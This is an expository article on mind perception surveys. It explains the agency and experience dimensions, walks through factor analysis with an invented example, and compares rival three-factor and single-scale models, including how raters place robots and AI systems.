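# Agency and experience in mind perception, and where people place AI systems

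## What mind perception surveys measure

Mind perception is the act of judging which mental capacities another being or thing has. For example, a person might think that a dog feels shame, that a newborn cannot plan, or that a chatbot understands its instructions, and may be right or wrong. Psychologists study these judgements mostly by survey, and since 2007 many of them have summarised the answers with two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is usually defined as the capacity to plan and act, and experience as the capacity to sense and feel, as in *Causes and consequences of mind perception* by Waytz, Gray and colleagues. Agency includes self-control, while experience includes pain, hunger, fear and joy. Both dimensions measure the capacities people attribute to a thing, so a robot could be rated high in agency even if it can do very little.

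### Targets, items and scales

Mind perception surveys ask people, called raters, to judge the mental capacities of beings or things, called targets. Each question about one capacity is a capacity item, and surveys differ considerably in how they present these items. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), the study that gave the field its two dimensions, showed raters two targets side by side and asked which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain. The five-point scale ran from "much more this one" under one picture, through "both equally", to "much more this one" under the other. An answer on this scale shows only how the two targets compare, so a rater who thinks neither a frog nor a robot can feel embarrassment will mark the same middle point as one who thinks both can feel it equally.

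Other surveys have people rate each target separately. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, showed a photograph with a label such as "a beetle" and asked how capable a beetle is of 40 things, from getting hungry to doing computations, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 6 (highly). Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, covered 26 targets, 14 of them AI systems, each with a name, a picture and a two-sentence description. They measured agency with two items on a scale from 0 to 100. One read "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" and the other was about self-control. Two more items, on pain and pleasure, measured experience. Four items are few for measuring two dimensions, but each of the 975 raters already had to rate 13 targets and answer further questions on moral agency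 (being able to do right or wrong) and moral patiency (being able to be wronged).

Some survey questions don't use a rating scale. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a report on a repeated survey about AI and morality, includes a question on whether any existing AI is sentient, with the answers yes, no and not sure. The researchers defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, and printed this definition on every page where the word appeared so respondents did not have to supply their own.

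### What the ratings are about

All of these formats measure what raters think a system's mind is like. Measuring the system's goal-directed capability requires a different method, which is to give it a goal that takes several steps to reach, such as repairing a faulty program, and record how often it succeeds. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that an AI system with subjective experience would have an internal experience from its own perspective, so that there would be something it is like to be that system. The survey collected opinions on the matter, some of them expert, but neither unanimous agreement nor a task score would settle whether a system feels anything.

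People's answers about an entity's mind can easily differ from the capacities it actually has. A rater may give a chess program the lowest score for planning even though it regularly beats them. Another may feel sure that the program suffers when it loses. A psychologist could learn something about the rater from that answer, but nothing about the program.

The idea that observers ascribe minds from outside owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Gray and colleagues cite for the view that a mind is in the eye of the beholder. Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and summarised it in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). To take this stance is to treat a thing as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an “Intentional Stance”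 on Moral Psychology*, compare it with two other ways of predicting. The physical stance relies on physics, which is enough for a billiard ball. The design stance relies on knowing what a thing is for, which is enough to expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. A novice facing a chess computer gets little use from either, and does better to assume that the machine is trying to win. This strategy works whether or not the machine really thinks. Dennett held, in a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), that some computers are intentional systems "whether or not any computer can be conscious". Theriault and Young treat agency as roughly what the stance picks out, but they observe that there is more to perceiving a mind, since a bored player could take the chess computer apart and make it into a toaster without a qualm.

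The stance is a way of dealing with a thing, but a survey records only what people are willing to say about it, and the two may differ. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites work on AI systems with bodies in which most indirect signs of mind perception, such as predictions of behaviour, differed from the minds people explicitly ascribed to them.

### From ratings to factors

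Forty items produce forty columns of numbers, and factor analysis is the usual way of reducing them to a few. An invented survey is enough to show how it works. Suppose that raters score four targets from 0 to 6 on four items, with these averages:

| Target | Planning | Self-control | Pain | Hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Robot | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
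| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Planning and self-control rise and fall together down the table, and the robot is second to the adult in both. Pain and hunger also rise and fall together, but in those columns the dog is level with the adult or close behind, and the robot is near the bottom. A correlation of 1 means two columns have a perfect linear relation, and 0 means they have none. Planning and self-control correlate at 0.98, as do pain and hunger. Planning and self-control each correlate less strongly with pain and hunger, at 0.24 to 0.61.

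A factor is an unobserved quantity that stands in for a group of items like these. The University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Exploratory Factor Analysis* takes its example from the decathlon, where good shot-putters tend to be good with the discus, and suggests "explosive arm strength" as a name for whatever lies behind both. A loading is the correlation between an item and a factor, so it runs from −1 to 1. With every item on a common scale, the model behind the method is a sum:

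rating = (loading on factor 1 × target's score on factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × target's score on factor 2) + remainder

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that many of these studies use, gives the following loadings for the invented table:

| Item | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.90 | −0.44 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
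| Self-control | 0.78 | −0.62 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Pain | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Hunger | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Share of variance | 71% | 29% | 50% | 50% |

Variance is the spread of ratings around their average. The square of a loading is the share of an item's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.90 means that the first unrotated factor accounts for 81% of the variance in the planning ratings. The average of the squared loadings in a factor's column is its share of the total variance. The two factors together account for 100% here only because the invented ratings are so regular, and they would leave some variance unexplained in real ratings.

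The unrotated columns are hard to interpret. The method makes the first factor account for as much variance as one factor can, so all four items load heavily on it and it looks like a general amount of mind. The second factor contrasts feeling with planning. Rotation turns the axes while the items stay where they are. The rotated columns come from varimax, a common method that keeps the axes at right angles and pushes loadings toward either high or low values. After rotation, planning and self-control clearly belong to one factor and pain and hunger to the other, and an analyst would probably label the factors "agency" and "experience".

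The unrotated and rotated factors reproduce the correlations in the ratings equally well and account for the same total variance. Rotation changes only how that variance is divided between the factors, in this case from 71 and 29 percent to an even split. A claim that one factor is much larger than the other therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the shares were calculated before or after rotation. The factor names also need some caution because the analyst chooses them. Yong and Pearce (2013), in *A Beginner's Guide to Factor Analysis*, warn that a name may describe a factor's items poorly, and that an item that loads on two factors is hard to interpret.

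### How many factors to keep

An analysis can extract many more factors than researchers want, so they have to decide how many to keep. The University of Virginia Library guide treats this as the most important decision in the procedure, ahead of the choice of rotation.

Researchers use several rules of thumb to decide how many factors to keep. The oldest keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue is a factor's share of the variance expressed in items, so a factor that accounts for 71% of the variance in four items has an eigenvalue of about 2.86. The reasoning is that a factor should account for more variance than a single item does. The invented table has eigenvalues of 2.86 and 1.14, so this rule keeps both factors. Another rule plots the eigenvalues in descending order and keeps those that come before the line flattens out, a point that sometimes has to be judged by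 eye. Parallel analysis is stricter. It shuffles the ratings hundreds of times, records how large the factors are by chance alone, and keeps the real factors that are larger than that.

These rules can give very different results. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, asked 100 people which of 60 mental capacities they would want in an advanced home robot. The first two rules suggested between 6 and 13 factors, and parallel analysis suggested 3 or 4. Weisman and colleagues tried to limit their own discretion by fixing the criteria in advance: an eigenvalue above 1, more than 5% of the total variance, and at least one item that loads more strongly on the factor than on any other.

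Researchers sometimes choose the number of factors themselves, even when the analysis finds a different number. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) had people rate a robot on 18 capacities. Their first experiment produced three factors: experience, agency, and a third that they labelled emotion understanding and morality. They then forced the analysis to produce two, which made their scores easier to compare with earlier work. That is a fair reason, but it means their two scales aren't independent evidence for two dimensions.

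### What the choice of targets, items and raters does

Removing the robot from the invented table and rerunning the analysis raises the first factor's share before rotation from 71% to 88% and lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.14 to 0.50, so the eigenvalue rule keeps only one factor. This happens even though the ratings of the other targets stay the same, because the robot was the only target with more planning than feeling. Among the adult, the dog and the rock, whichever has more of one capacity has at least as much of all the others.

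Real surveys vary just as much in the targets they include. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, count anywhere from one to 36 targets in earlier studies, and note that too many or too few targets of one type could make a result hard to generalise. To avoid this, they used about 40 targets, split almost evenly between humans, other animals and everything else. Rating 40 targets on six items already took 240 ratings per person, so they used only 11 capacities across their four studies, and they concede that these may miss much of mental life.

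A survey can only reveal factors that its questions cover. Malle notes that none of the 18 capacities in the 2007 survey concerned perception. If the invented table had a column for seeing, a robot with cameras might score as high as the dog, and "experience" would then start to split into separate factors. Some questions also suit some targets poorly. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, argue that people sometimes sense a mind in a machine to which they could never attribute hunger. They instead used scales between pairs of opposite words and found two dimensions, which they called emotion and intelligence and matched to experience and agency.

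Survey results also depend on who the raters are and on their mood and circumstances. Tzelios and colleagues used psychology undergraduates, mostly 19 or 20 years old, while Weisman and colleagues recruited American adults from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Tzelios and colleagues mention later research in which a three-part structure held for samples from the United States but less well for samples from other countries. According to Waytz and colleagues, loneliness leads people to ascribe more mental states to pets and machines. The analyst must also choose whether to average across raters, which leaves only differences between targets, or to keep the differences between raters in the data.

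### Points in dispute

Researchers have not settled how many dimensions mind perception has. Gray and colleagues found two. Weisman and colleagues found three, and Malle also found three, but with different contents. Tzelios and colleagues found a single scale from no mind to a highly developed one.

Researchers also disagree about where AI systems fall. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites one finding that puts the emotional capacity of language models level with a rock's, and another indicating that most people may see authentic mental states, or even consciousness, in AI.

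The remaining dispute is whether perceived agency tracks capability, meaning whether people give higher ratings for planning and self-control to systems that achieve more when they pursue a goal. They would not necessarily do so, because a rater answering an item about making plans may be thinking of either skill at reaching a goal or goal-directedness, which is how far a system organises its behaviour towards a goal at all.

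## The two-dimension view: agency and experience

Psychologists used to assume that people place minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. In *How do we know who has a mind?*, Daniel Wegner, the senior author of the 2007 study, told Li that an adult human has the most mind on this scale, a baby a little less, a man in a vegetative state less again, and a dead person none. Wegner, Heather Gray and Kurt Gray set out to test whether one scale is enough.

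### Who took part and what they did

Gray and colleagues ran their study on a public website. Visitors first saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 targets, then chose one of 24 surveys. Eighteen surveys each covered a single mental capacity, such as hunger or planning, and six covered personal judgements, such as which of two targets the visitor liked more. In every survey, visitors compared all 78 pairs of targets on the five-point scale. Someone who chose the hunger survey would compare each pair, such as the frog and God, only on hunger, and would judge planning or pain only if they took another survey.

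Seven of the targets were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the rater. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reproduces the descriptions of the targets, which varied widely. The dog was described as Charlie, a three-year-old springer spaniel and a beloved member of a family, and the frog was described in a few lines about ponds and streams. For God and the dead woman, raters had to draw on their own beliefs.

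The 2,399 completed surveys came from 2,040 people, who found the site through links from other research groups and lists of online psychology studies. Their average age was 30, 64% were female, 78% were white and 70% identified as Christian. The sample was self-selected, since people chose both whether to visit the site and which capacity to judge. Gray and colleagues found no consistent sign that particular groups favoured particular surveys, but the results depended somewhat on who was answering. They split the raters into two groups in nine ways, such as by gender, age or politics, and compared the groups on both factors for every target. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance alone would produce. Republicans, for example, saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did.

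For each capacity, the researchers then averaged each target's ratings across everyone who took that survey. This gave a table of 13 rows and 18 columns, laid out like the invented survey of an adult, a dog, a robot and a rock. The 24 surveys averaged about 100 completions each, and each completion compared a target with the 12 others, so a typical cell is based on roughly 1,200 comparisons. The averages are therefore fairly precise, but they don't show any disagreement between raters.

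### The two factors

Principal component analysis of these averages produced two factors with eigenvalues above 1. The first had an eigenvalue of 15.85, which is 88% of the variance in the 18 items, and the second had an eigenvalue of 1.46, or 8%. After varimax rotation, the loadings were as follows:

| Capacity item | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Fear | 0.93 | 0.31 |
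| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Pleasure | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Rage | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Desire | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Personality | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Pride | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Embarrassment | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Joy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Morality | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Communication | 0.66 | 0.74 |
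| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The correlations implied by these loadings give the clearest case for a second factor. When two factors are at right angles, the correlation between two items is approximately the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. For hunger and pain this gives 0.97 × 0.89 + 0.15 × 0.41, or 0.92. For hunger and self-control it gives 0.97 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.97, or 0.32. How much hunger raters ascribed to a target therefore predicts how much pain they ascribed to it very well, but predicts how much self-control they ascribed to it poorly. The first factor before rotation would, on its own, predict a correlation of about 0.64 between hunger and self-control, twice the 0.32 calculated from both factors.

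Self-control, morality and memory all load on the agency factor more strongly than planning does, although the name "agency" suggests planning and acting. Planning also has a sizeable loading on experience. The wording of the items takes the factor further from its name, since self-control meant restraining one's desires, emotions or impulses, and morality meant telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. A target with a high agency score is therefore something like a responsible adult, which is different from something that is good at reaching goals. Malle also finds the factor mixed, because emotion recognition, memory and morality are less obviously agentic than planning and self-control, whereas the leading experience items form a coherent set of bodily states and feelings.

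Later researchers have often measured agency with only planning and self-control. Ladak and colleagues did so, as did Gray and Wegner (2012) in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, where they used the two dimensions to explain why humanlike robots unsettle people. Agency in these surveys is narrower than the factor found in 2007 and closer to the idea of pursuing a goal.

Several items load almost equally on both factors. Thought and communication load only slightly more on agency than on experience. Consciousness, which the survey described as having experiences and being aware of things, loads more on experience by only 0.02. A target scored high on these items only if it scored fairly high on both factors. The survey therefore gives little support for treating perceived consciousness as part of experience alone, although the published list of items puts it there.

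After rotation, experience and agency each account for just under half of the variance. Their squared loadings in the table add up to about 8.7 and 8.6, out of a possible 18. Gray and colleagues reported 88% for experience and 8% for agency, which led a 2017 Econlib blog post to call agency a remote second, but those are the shares before rotation. The 88% belongs to the unrotated first factor, which combines experience and agency almost equally and on which all 18 items load at about 0.8 or higher. This factor measures a general amount of mind, and those who believe in a single dimension think it accounts for nearly all of mind perception.

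### Kismet, God, the infant and the dog

Kismet was a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and most raters would have known it only from the survey. They saw a photograph and read that it was one of a new class of "sociable" robots, which perceived social signals by sight and sound and responded with its gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles". They read nothing about plans, memory or any task Kismet could complete, so those who judged its capacity to plan had to rely on the picture, the description and what they already believed about robots.

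Gray and colleagues plotted the 13 targets by their scores on the two factors, with each axis running from 0 to 1. Kismet's agency fell between that of the chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl. Its experience was close to zero, near the dead woman's and, as Econlib points out, slightly below it. Some of the other targets make useful comparisons:

| Target | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
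| Adult human | High | High |
| God | High | Close to zero |
| Kismet | Middling | Close to zero |
| Dog | Low | Close to an adult human's |
| Infant | Low | High |
| Fetus, man in vegetative state | Low | About 0.5 |
| Dead woman | Low | Slightly above Kismet's |

Raters saw God as able to act and exercise restraint but hardly able to feel, and they saw the infant the other way round. Ranking the two on a single scale would misdescribe half of what the raters thought. Wegner found the result for God striking because it meant people did not think God could share human emotions or desires, and Li notes that most of these raters were Christians. In a later book, Gray and Wegner call the two types "thinking doers" and "vulnerable feelers", according to UNC Endeavors' *Welcome to the Mind Club*.

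The researchers anchored the scores at 0 and 1 to make the plot easier to interpret, so a score near zero puts a target near the bottom of these 13. It doesn't mean that raters thought Kismet felt nothing at all, because they only compared targets with each other. The experience factor also puts a machine at a disadvantage, since hunger, fear and pain have the highest loadings.

Raters gave a dead woman a higher score for experience than a working robot, possibly because the survey told them to use their own beliefs about people who have died, and some may have had an afterlife in mind. The evidence for this explanation is thin. When Gray and colleagues compared raters with stronger and weaker beliefs in an afterlife, they described differences for God, the infant, the girl and several other living targets, but none for the dead woman.

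The middle scores of the fetus and the man in the vegetative state are ambiguous too. The Harvard Gazette article about the study, *What does it mean to have a mind?*, takes them as a sign that people disagree about whether these two can feel. That may be true, but the average would be the same if every rater thought they could feel a little.

### Punishment and harm

The six personal judgements provide a separate argument for two dimensions. In four of them, raters chose which target they liked more, would save from destruction, would make happy, and thought more likely to have a soul. All four judgements correlated with both factors, at between 0.38 and 0.72. Gray and colleagues suggest that the idea of a single dimension arose because people draw on agency and experience together when they value minds overall.

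The other two judgements came apart. One asked raters to suppose that both targets had caused a person's death, and to say which deserved punishment more. The other asked which of the two it would be more painful to harm if the rater were forced to harm one. The correlations were:

| Judgement | With agency | With experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Painful to harm | 0.26 | 0.85 |

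Each difference was statistically significant (z = 2.86 for punishment and 2.10 for harm). If raters had considered only how much mind a target had overall, the targets they most wanted to punish should also have been the ones they least wanted to hurt, but they were not. Although the second factor accounted for only 8% of the variance before rotation, the two judgements would be hard to distinguish without it. Gray and colleagues connected this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents and moral patients. On their account, people hold a thing responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, and grant it rights to the extent that they see experience in it.

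Kurt Gray gave the Harvard Gazette two examples of how perceived agency and experience affect moral judgement. Courts weigh a defendant's agency when they consider an insanity defence. Turning off life support for a man in a vegetative state feels more wrong to people who think he has feelings than to those who think he has none. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) went much further in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, arguing that all moral judgement rests on a template of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. If they are right, people look for agency and experience whenever they make a moral judgement, and it would not be surprising that surveys keep finding these two dimensions.

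The correlations are weaker evidence than this theory needs. They show that the judgements and the ratings vary together across targets, but a rater might refuse to harm the infant simply because it is small and helpless. Each correlation is also based on only 13 targets. If these were a random sample of everything whose mind people might judge, a correlation of 0.82 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.94, and one of 0.22 with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. The two correlations probably do differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

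### Thirteen targets, one of them a robot

The small number of targets also affects how many factors pass the eigenvalue threshold of 1. Average ratings for 13 targets can yield at most 12 factors, however many items there are. The eigenvalues of 18 items always add up to 18, so the 12 factors would have an average eigenvalue of 1.5 even if the ratings were pure noise, and several would pass the threshold. The second factor passed with 1.46, which is therefore no evidence in its favour.

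A better argument for the second factor is that it is much larger than the ones after it. The first factor accounts for 15.85, which leaves 2.15, and the second accounts for about two-thirds of that. The remaining ten factors share 0.69, an average of 0.07 each. This gap and the large number of comparisons behind each average rating make it unlikely that noise in the ratings produced the second factor. The researchers' choice of targets could still have produced it. God and Kismet are the clearest cases of agency without much experience, and a survey without them would give less reason to include a second factor. Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau found a single dimension using a much wider range of targets.

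Kismet was also the only machine in the study, so the results can't show whether people would rate other machines as low for experience. A blogger at Econlib took the score as a sign that people think robots aren't conscious, and was willing to bet that even a human mind emulated on a computer would get less than 0.6 for experience. In *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson replied that "robot" is not a useful category, and that Kismet's low score reveals as little about other robots as a Barbie doll's would about other things with two legs. He thought raters had correctly guessed that Kismet was bad at most of the 18 capacities, and that they would give higher scores to a machine that seemed good at many of them.

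These predictions differ, and testing them requires more than one machine. Ladak and colleagues have since included 14 AI systems in a study and found that people saw them as having low to moderate agency and even less experience. This pattern resembles Kismet's position but does not explain it.

### Replications in Japan and the United States

Takahashi and colleagues tested the two dimensions on a different population, with different targets and a different scale. They surveyed 500 Japanese people aged 17 to 75, half men and half women. Each person rated seven targets, presented in words without pictures: an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. They scored each target separately, first from 1 to 5 on the 18 capacities from the 2007 study, and then from 1 to 7 on 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm or irrational and rational.

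The capacity items again produced two factors with eigenvalues above 1 (11.4 and 2.2), which explained 63.4% and 12.3% of the variance. The adjectives produced the emotion and intelligence factors (55.1% and 14.3% of the variance) and a small third factor, which the researchers set aside because it did not correlate with either capacity factor. Emotion correlated with experience at 0.80, and intelligence correlated with agency at 0.75.

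The labels on the capacity factors are open to question, however. The published loadings are unrotated, and all 18 items load at 0.62 or higher on the factor called experience, including planning (0.65) and self-control (0.75). As in the invented table before rotation, the first factor looks like a general amount of mind and the second is a contrast, with positive loadings for planning (0.59) and memory (0.47) and negative ones for hunger (−0.57) and pain (−0.52). Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives a much more familiar picture:

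| Item | Experience, after turning | Agency, after turning |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Pain | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Consciousness | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Self-control | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Planning | 0.05 | 0.87 |

This is close to the 2007 American result, including the ambiguous position of consciousness, so the Japanese survey supports the two dimensions more strongly than its labels suggest.

The same point casts doubt on the survey's most surprising finding, that the robot and the supercomputer scored higher on agency than adult humans did. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to artificial things than Westerners do, perhaps because of a tradition in which objects can have minds. But on the unrotated factor, a target scores higher on agency for lacking hunger and pain as well as for being able to plan. A supercomputer could therefore outscore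 a friend even if raters thought the friend was better at planning. A cultural difference is possible, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

Weisman and colleagues directly replicated the 2007 survey before running their own studies. They used the same 13 targets, 18 capacities and 78 pairs, and obtained the original photographs from Heather Gray. The main change was that short labels such as "Charlie, family dog" replaced the longer descriptions. They paid 248 American adults 75 cents each to take part, with 10 to 17 people rating each capacity. Two factors emerged again, with agency accounting for 42% of the variance and experience for 39% after rotation. Weisman and colleagues contrast these shares with the original 88% and 8%, which were calculated before rotation. The contrast disappears when the original shares are also calculated after rotation, so the replication is even closer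 than they say.

Pain (0.92), fear (0.89) and hunger (0.88) still had the highest loadings on experience. Agency changed more, with planning now loading highest at 0.91 and self-control falling from 0.97 to 0.64. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage also moved from experience to agency, but this matters little because all four had loaded on both factors in 2007. The shift from self-control to planning is more important for interpreting a robot's agency score, because planning concerns reaching a goal, while self-control concerns resisting an impulse.

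Weisman and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 549 new raters and 40 capacities, including seeing, doing computations and making choices. The same two dimensions appeared, which is evidence that they were not a product of the earlier, shorter list. One factor explained 34% of the variance. Telling right from wrong had its highest loading (0.95), and working toward a goal also loaded on it (0.79). The other factor explained 29%, with the highest loadings for pain and fear (0.87 each).

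Both American replications kept the original 13 targets, so they do not show how much the result depends on that choice. They also kept the original procedure, in which each rater compares many targets on one capacity. Weisman and colleagues concluded that agency and experience reliably describe how people compare different beings. They doubted that the two dimensions describe how people think a mind is structured, because ratings of many capacities for a single target produced three factors instead.

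## The rival views: three dimensions, or one

Weisman and colleagues questioned what a comparison of targets can show. In the 2007 survey, people who judged hunger ranked the 13 targets in much the same order as other people who judged fear, so hunger and fear loaded on the same factor. That doesn't mean anyone thinks of hunger and fear as related. Countries with more dentists per head also tend to have more cars per head, but few people would call dentistry and driving the same kind of thing. Weisman and colleagues argue that to find out how people think the parts of a mind fit together, researchers should ask each person about many capacities of the same target.

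### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure. In their first study, 405 American adults each rated either a beetle or a robot on all 40 capacities. People disagree about beetles and robots, whereas almost everyone would give an adult human top marks for everything, leaving little variation to analyse. The pair also allowed a comparison between a living thing and an artefact. The second study repeated the first with 406 new raters, and in the third, 200 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 targets, including a stapler, a car, a microbe, a chimpanzee and a human adult.

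The criteria that the researchers had fixed in advance left exactly three factors in all four studies. They called them body, heart and mind. These are some of the loadings from the first study, after varimax rotation:

| Capacity item | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Experiencing pain | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Having free will | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
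| Feeling embarrassed | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Experiencing guilt | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Experiencing joy | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Telling right from wrong | −0.04 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Exercising self-restraint | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Remembering things | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Seeing things | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.63 |
| Working toward a goal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Doing computations | −0.73 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

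Each factor mixes capacities that the two-dimension view separates. Heart includes guilt and embarrassment, which are feelings, but also self-restraint and telling right from wrong, which had some of the highest loadings on agency in 2007. Mind combines seeing and hearing with remembering and working toward a goal. Even body, which is mostly hunger, pain and tiredness, includes free will. Across the four studies, body accounted for 35% to 40% of the variance, heart for 26% to 31% and mind for 16% to 20%.

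Free will seems out of place in the same factor as hunger. Weisman and colleagues suspect that ordinary speakers use the phrase to mean the ability to start moving without an outside push, which a beetle has. They similarly suggest that holding beliefs loaded on heart (0.77) because "beliefs" can mean moral convictions. The factors reflect how raters understood the words, which may differ from how a philosopher would use them.

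These three factors describe the robot more informatively than two dimensions do. Raters readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, but largely denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong. This puts the robot fairly high on mind and low on body and heart. The two-dimension description gives it middling agency and almost no experience. That treats a lack of hunger and pain as a lack of nearly all experience, although raters think robots can perceive. It also averages goal-directed agency, which raters grant, with moral agency, which they withhold. The two agency items that Ladak and colleagues used for AI systems also fall under different factors, working towards goals under mind and self-control under heart.

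### Affect, moral regulation and reality interaction

Malle also found three dimensions but started from a different complaint, that the 2007 list left out whole areas of mental life and covered others with a single item. In the first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 targets on 28 capacities. The targets included a city council, a large company and "the most advanced robot in 2050". In the second, 415 people recruited online rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on 54 capacities. In both studies, parallel analysis suggested three factors, which accounted for about two-thirds of the variance.

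Malle named the first factor affect, and it covers hunger and pain as well as anger and joy. Moral and mental regulation covers having values, feeling shame, deliberating and planning. Reality interaction covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating, and in the second study it also included learning and moving. Malle suggests that people group capacities by what a mind does with them, such as dealing with the physical world or governing its own behaviour, and that the items in a factor need not be similar in meaning.

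Malle's three dimensions correspond roughly to the body, heart and mind of Weisman and colleagues, and Malle attributes some of the differences to the choice of items. Both models split the old agency factor, separating perception and memory from morality. But they differ on goals. In Malle's studies, planning and setting goals fall under moral and mental regulation, whereas in those of Weisman and colleagues, working toward a goal goes with seeing and remembering. The wording of the items may explain this difference. A robot vacuum cleaner works toward a goal that someone else chose, while setting a goal sounds more like deciding what is worth doing. If so, a small change in an item about goals could change a machine's rating considerably.

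Agency also does not split cleanly into two dimensions. When Malle allowed the factors to correlate in the first study, moral and mental regulation correlated with reality interaction at 0.42, but with affect at only 0.21. A defender of two dimensions could fairly describe regulation and reality interaction as two parts of agency.

Later papers sometimes cite Malle's model as having five dimensions because of the last study. In that study, 304 people rated what an adult, a toddler, a home robot or a military robot can do, and their ratings gave the usual three factors. Another 159 people rated which capacities they would like a home or military robot to have. For these ratings, the eigenvalue rule suggested eight factors, the plot of eigenvalues six, and parallel analysis three. Malle could not interpret the three-factor solution but found that five factors separated the items cleanly. Affect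 split into negative feelings and positive, social feelings, and moral regulation split into moral cognition and social cognition (the understanding of other minds).

Malle then built a 20-item questionnaire, with four items for each of the five dimensions, that can be scored as five scales or three. Although researchers who use all five scales naturally describe a five-dimension model, Malle found all five dimensions only when people said what they wanted in a robot. A parent might want a home robot to be patient and affectionate but never angry, and that preference would separate good feelings from bad ones even if the parent thought a robot could have neither.

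Malle chose robots as targets because people have no settled view of robots' minds, which makes robots useful for studying how people think about minds in general. The paper reports which capacities group together but gives no average scores for the robots, so it doesn't show where people place robots on the resulting dimensions.

### A single scale

To avoid the uneven target lists of earlier studies, Tzelios and colleagues included a fertilised human egg, a person with dementia, a murderer, a cockroach, a virus, a cyclone, a court of law, the United Nations, God, Google and the iPhone's voice assistant Siri. Across four studies, 270 psychology students each rated every target on every capacity. They did not compare targets in pairs, and no result depended on combining one person's ratings of pain with another's ratings of planning.

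The capacities varied between the studies on purpose. Memory, self-control, morality and hunger appeared in all four. The first study added five others, including sensing the environment and being aware of the passage of time, and the next two kept only pain and desire from these five. The last study replaced pain and desire with fear and pleasure, to see whether emotions would bring out another dimension. They did not. In every study one principal component accounted for most of the variance:

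| Study | Raters | Targets | Capacities | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 40 | 9 | 84.8% |
| 2a | 39 | 40 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 2b | 38 | 40 | 6 | 82.2% |
| 3 | 156 | 43 | 6 | 79.7% |

The researchers used nine rules to determine the number of components. They also repeated each analysis 500 times on random resamples of the raters, to check that the result did not depend on a few individuals. All nine rules indicated one component in Studies 2b and 3. In the other two studies, eight rules indicated one component and the ninth most often indicated two.

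Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau also offer an explanation for why other researchers keep finding agency and experience. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference paper that appears to describe the same data, they forced the analysis to produce two factors. The result roughly matched agency and experience, although the second factor had an eigenvalue below 1. So researchers who assume two dimensions and extract two factors will get the familiar pair, whether or not the second is large enough to matter.

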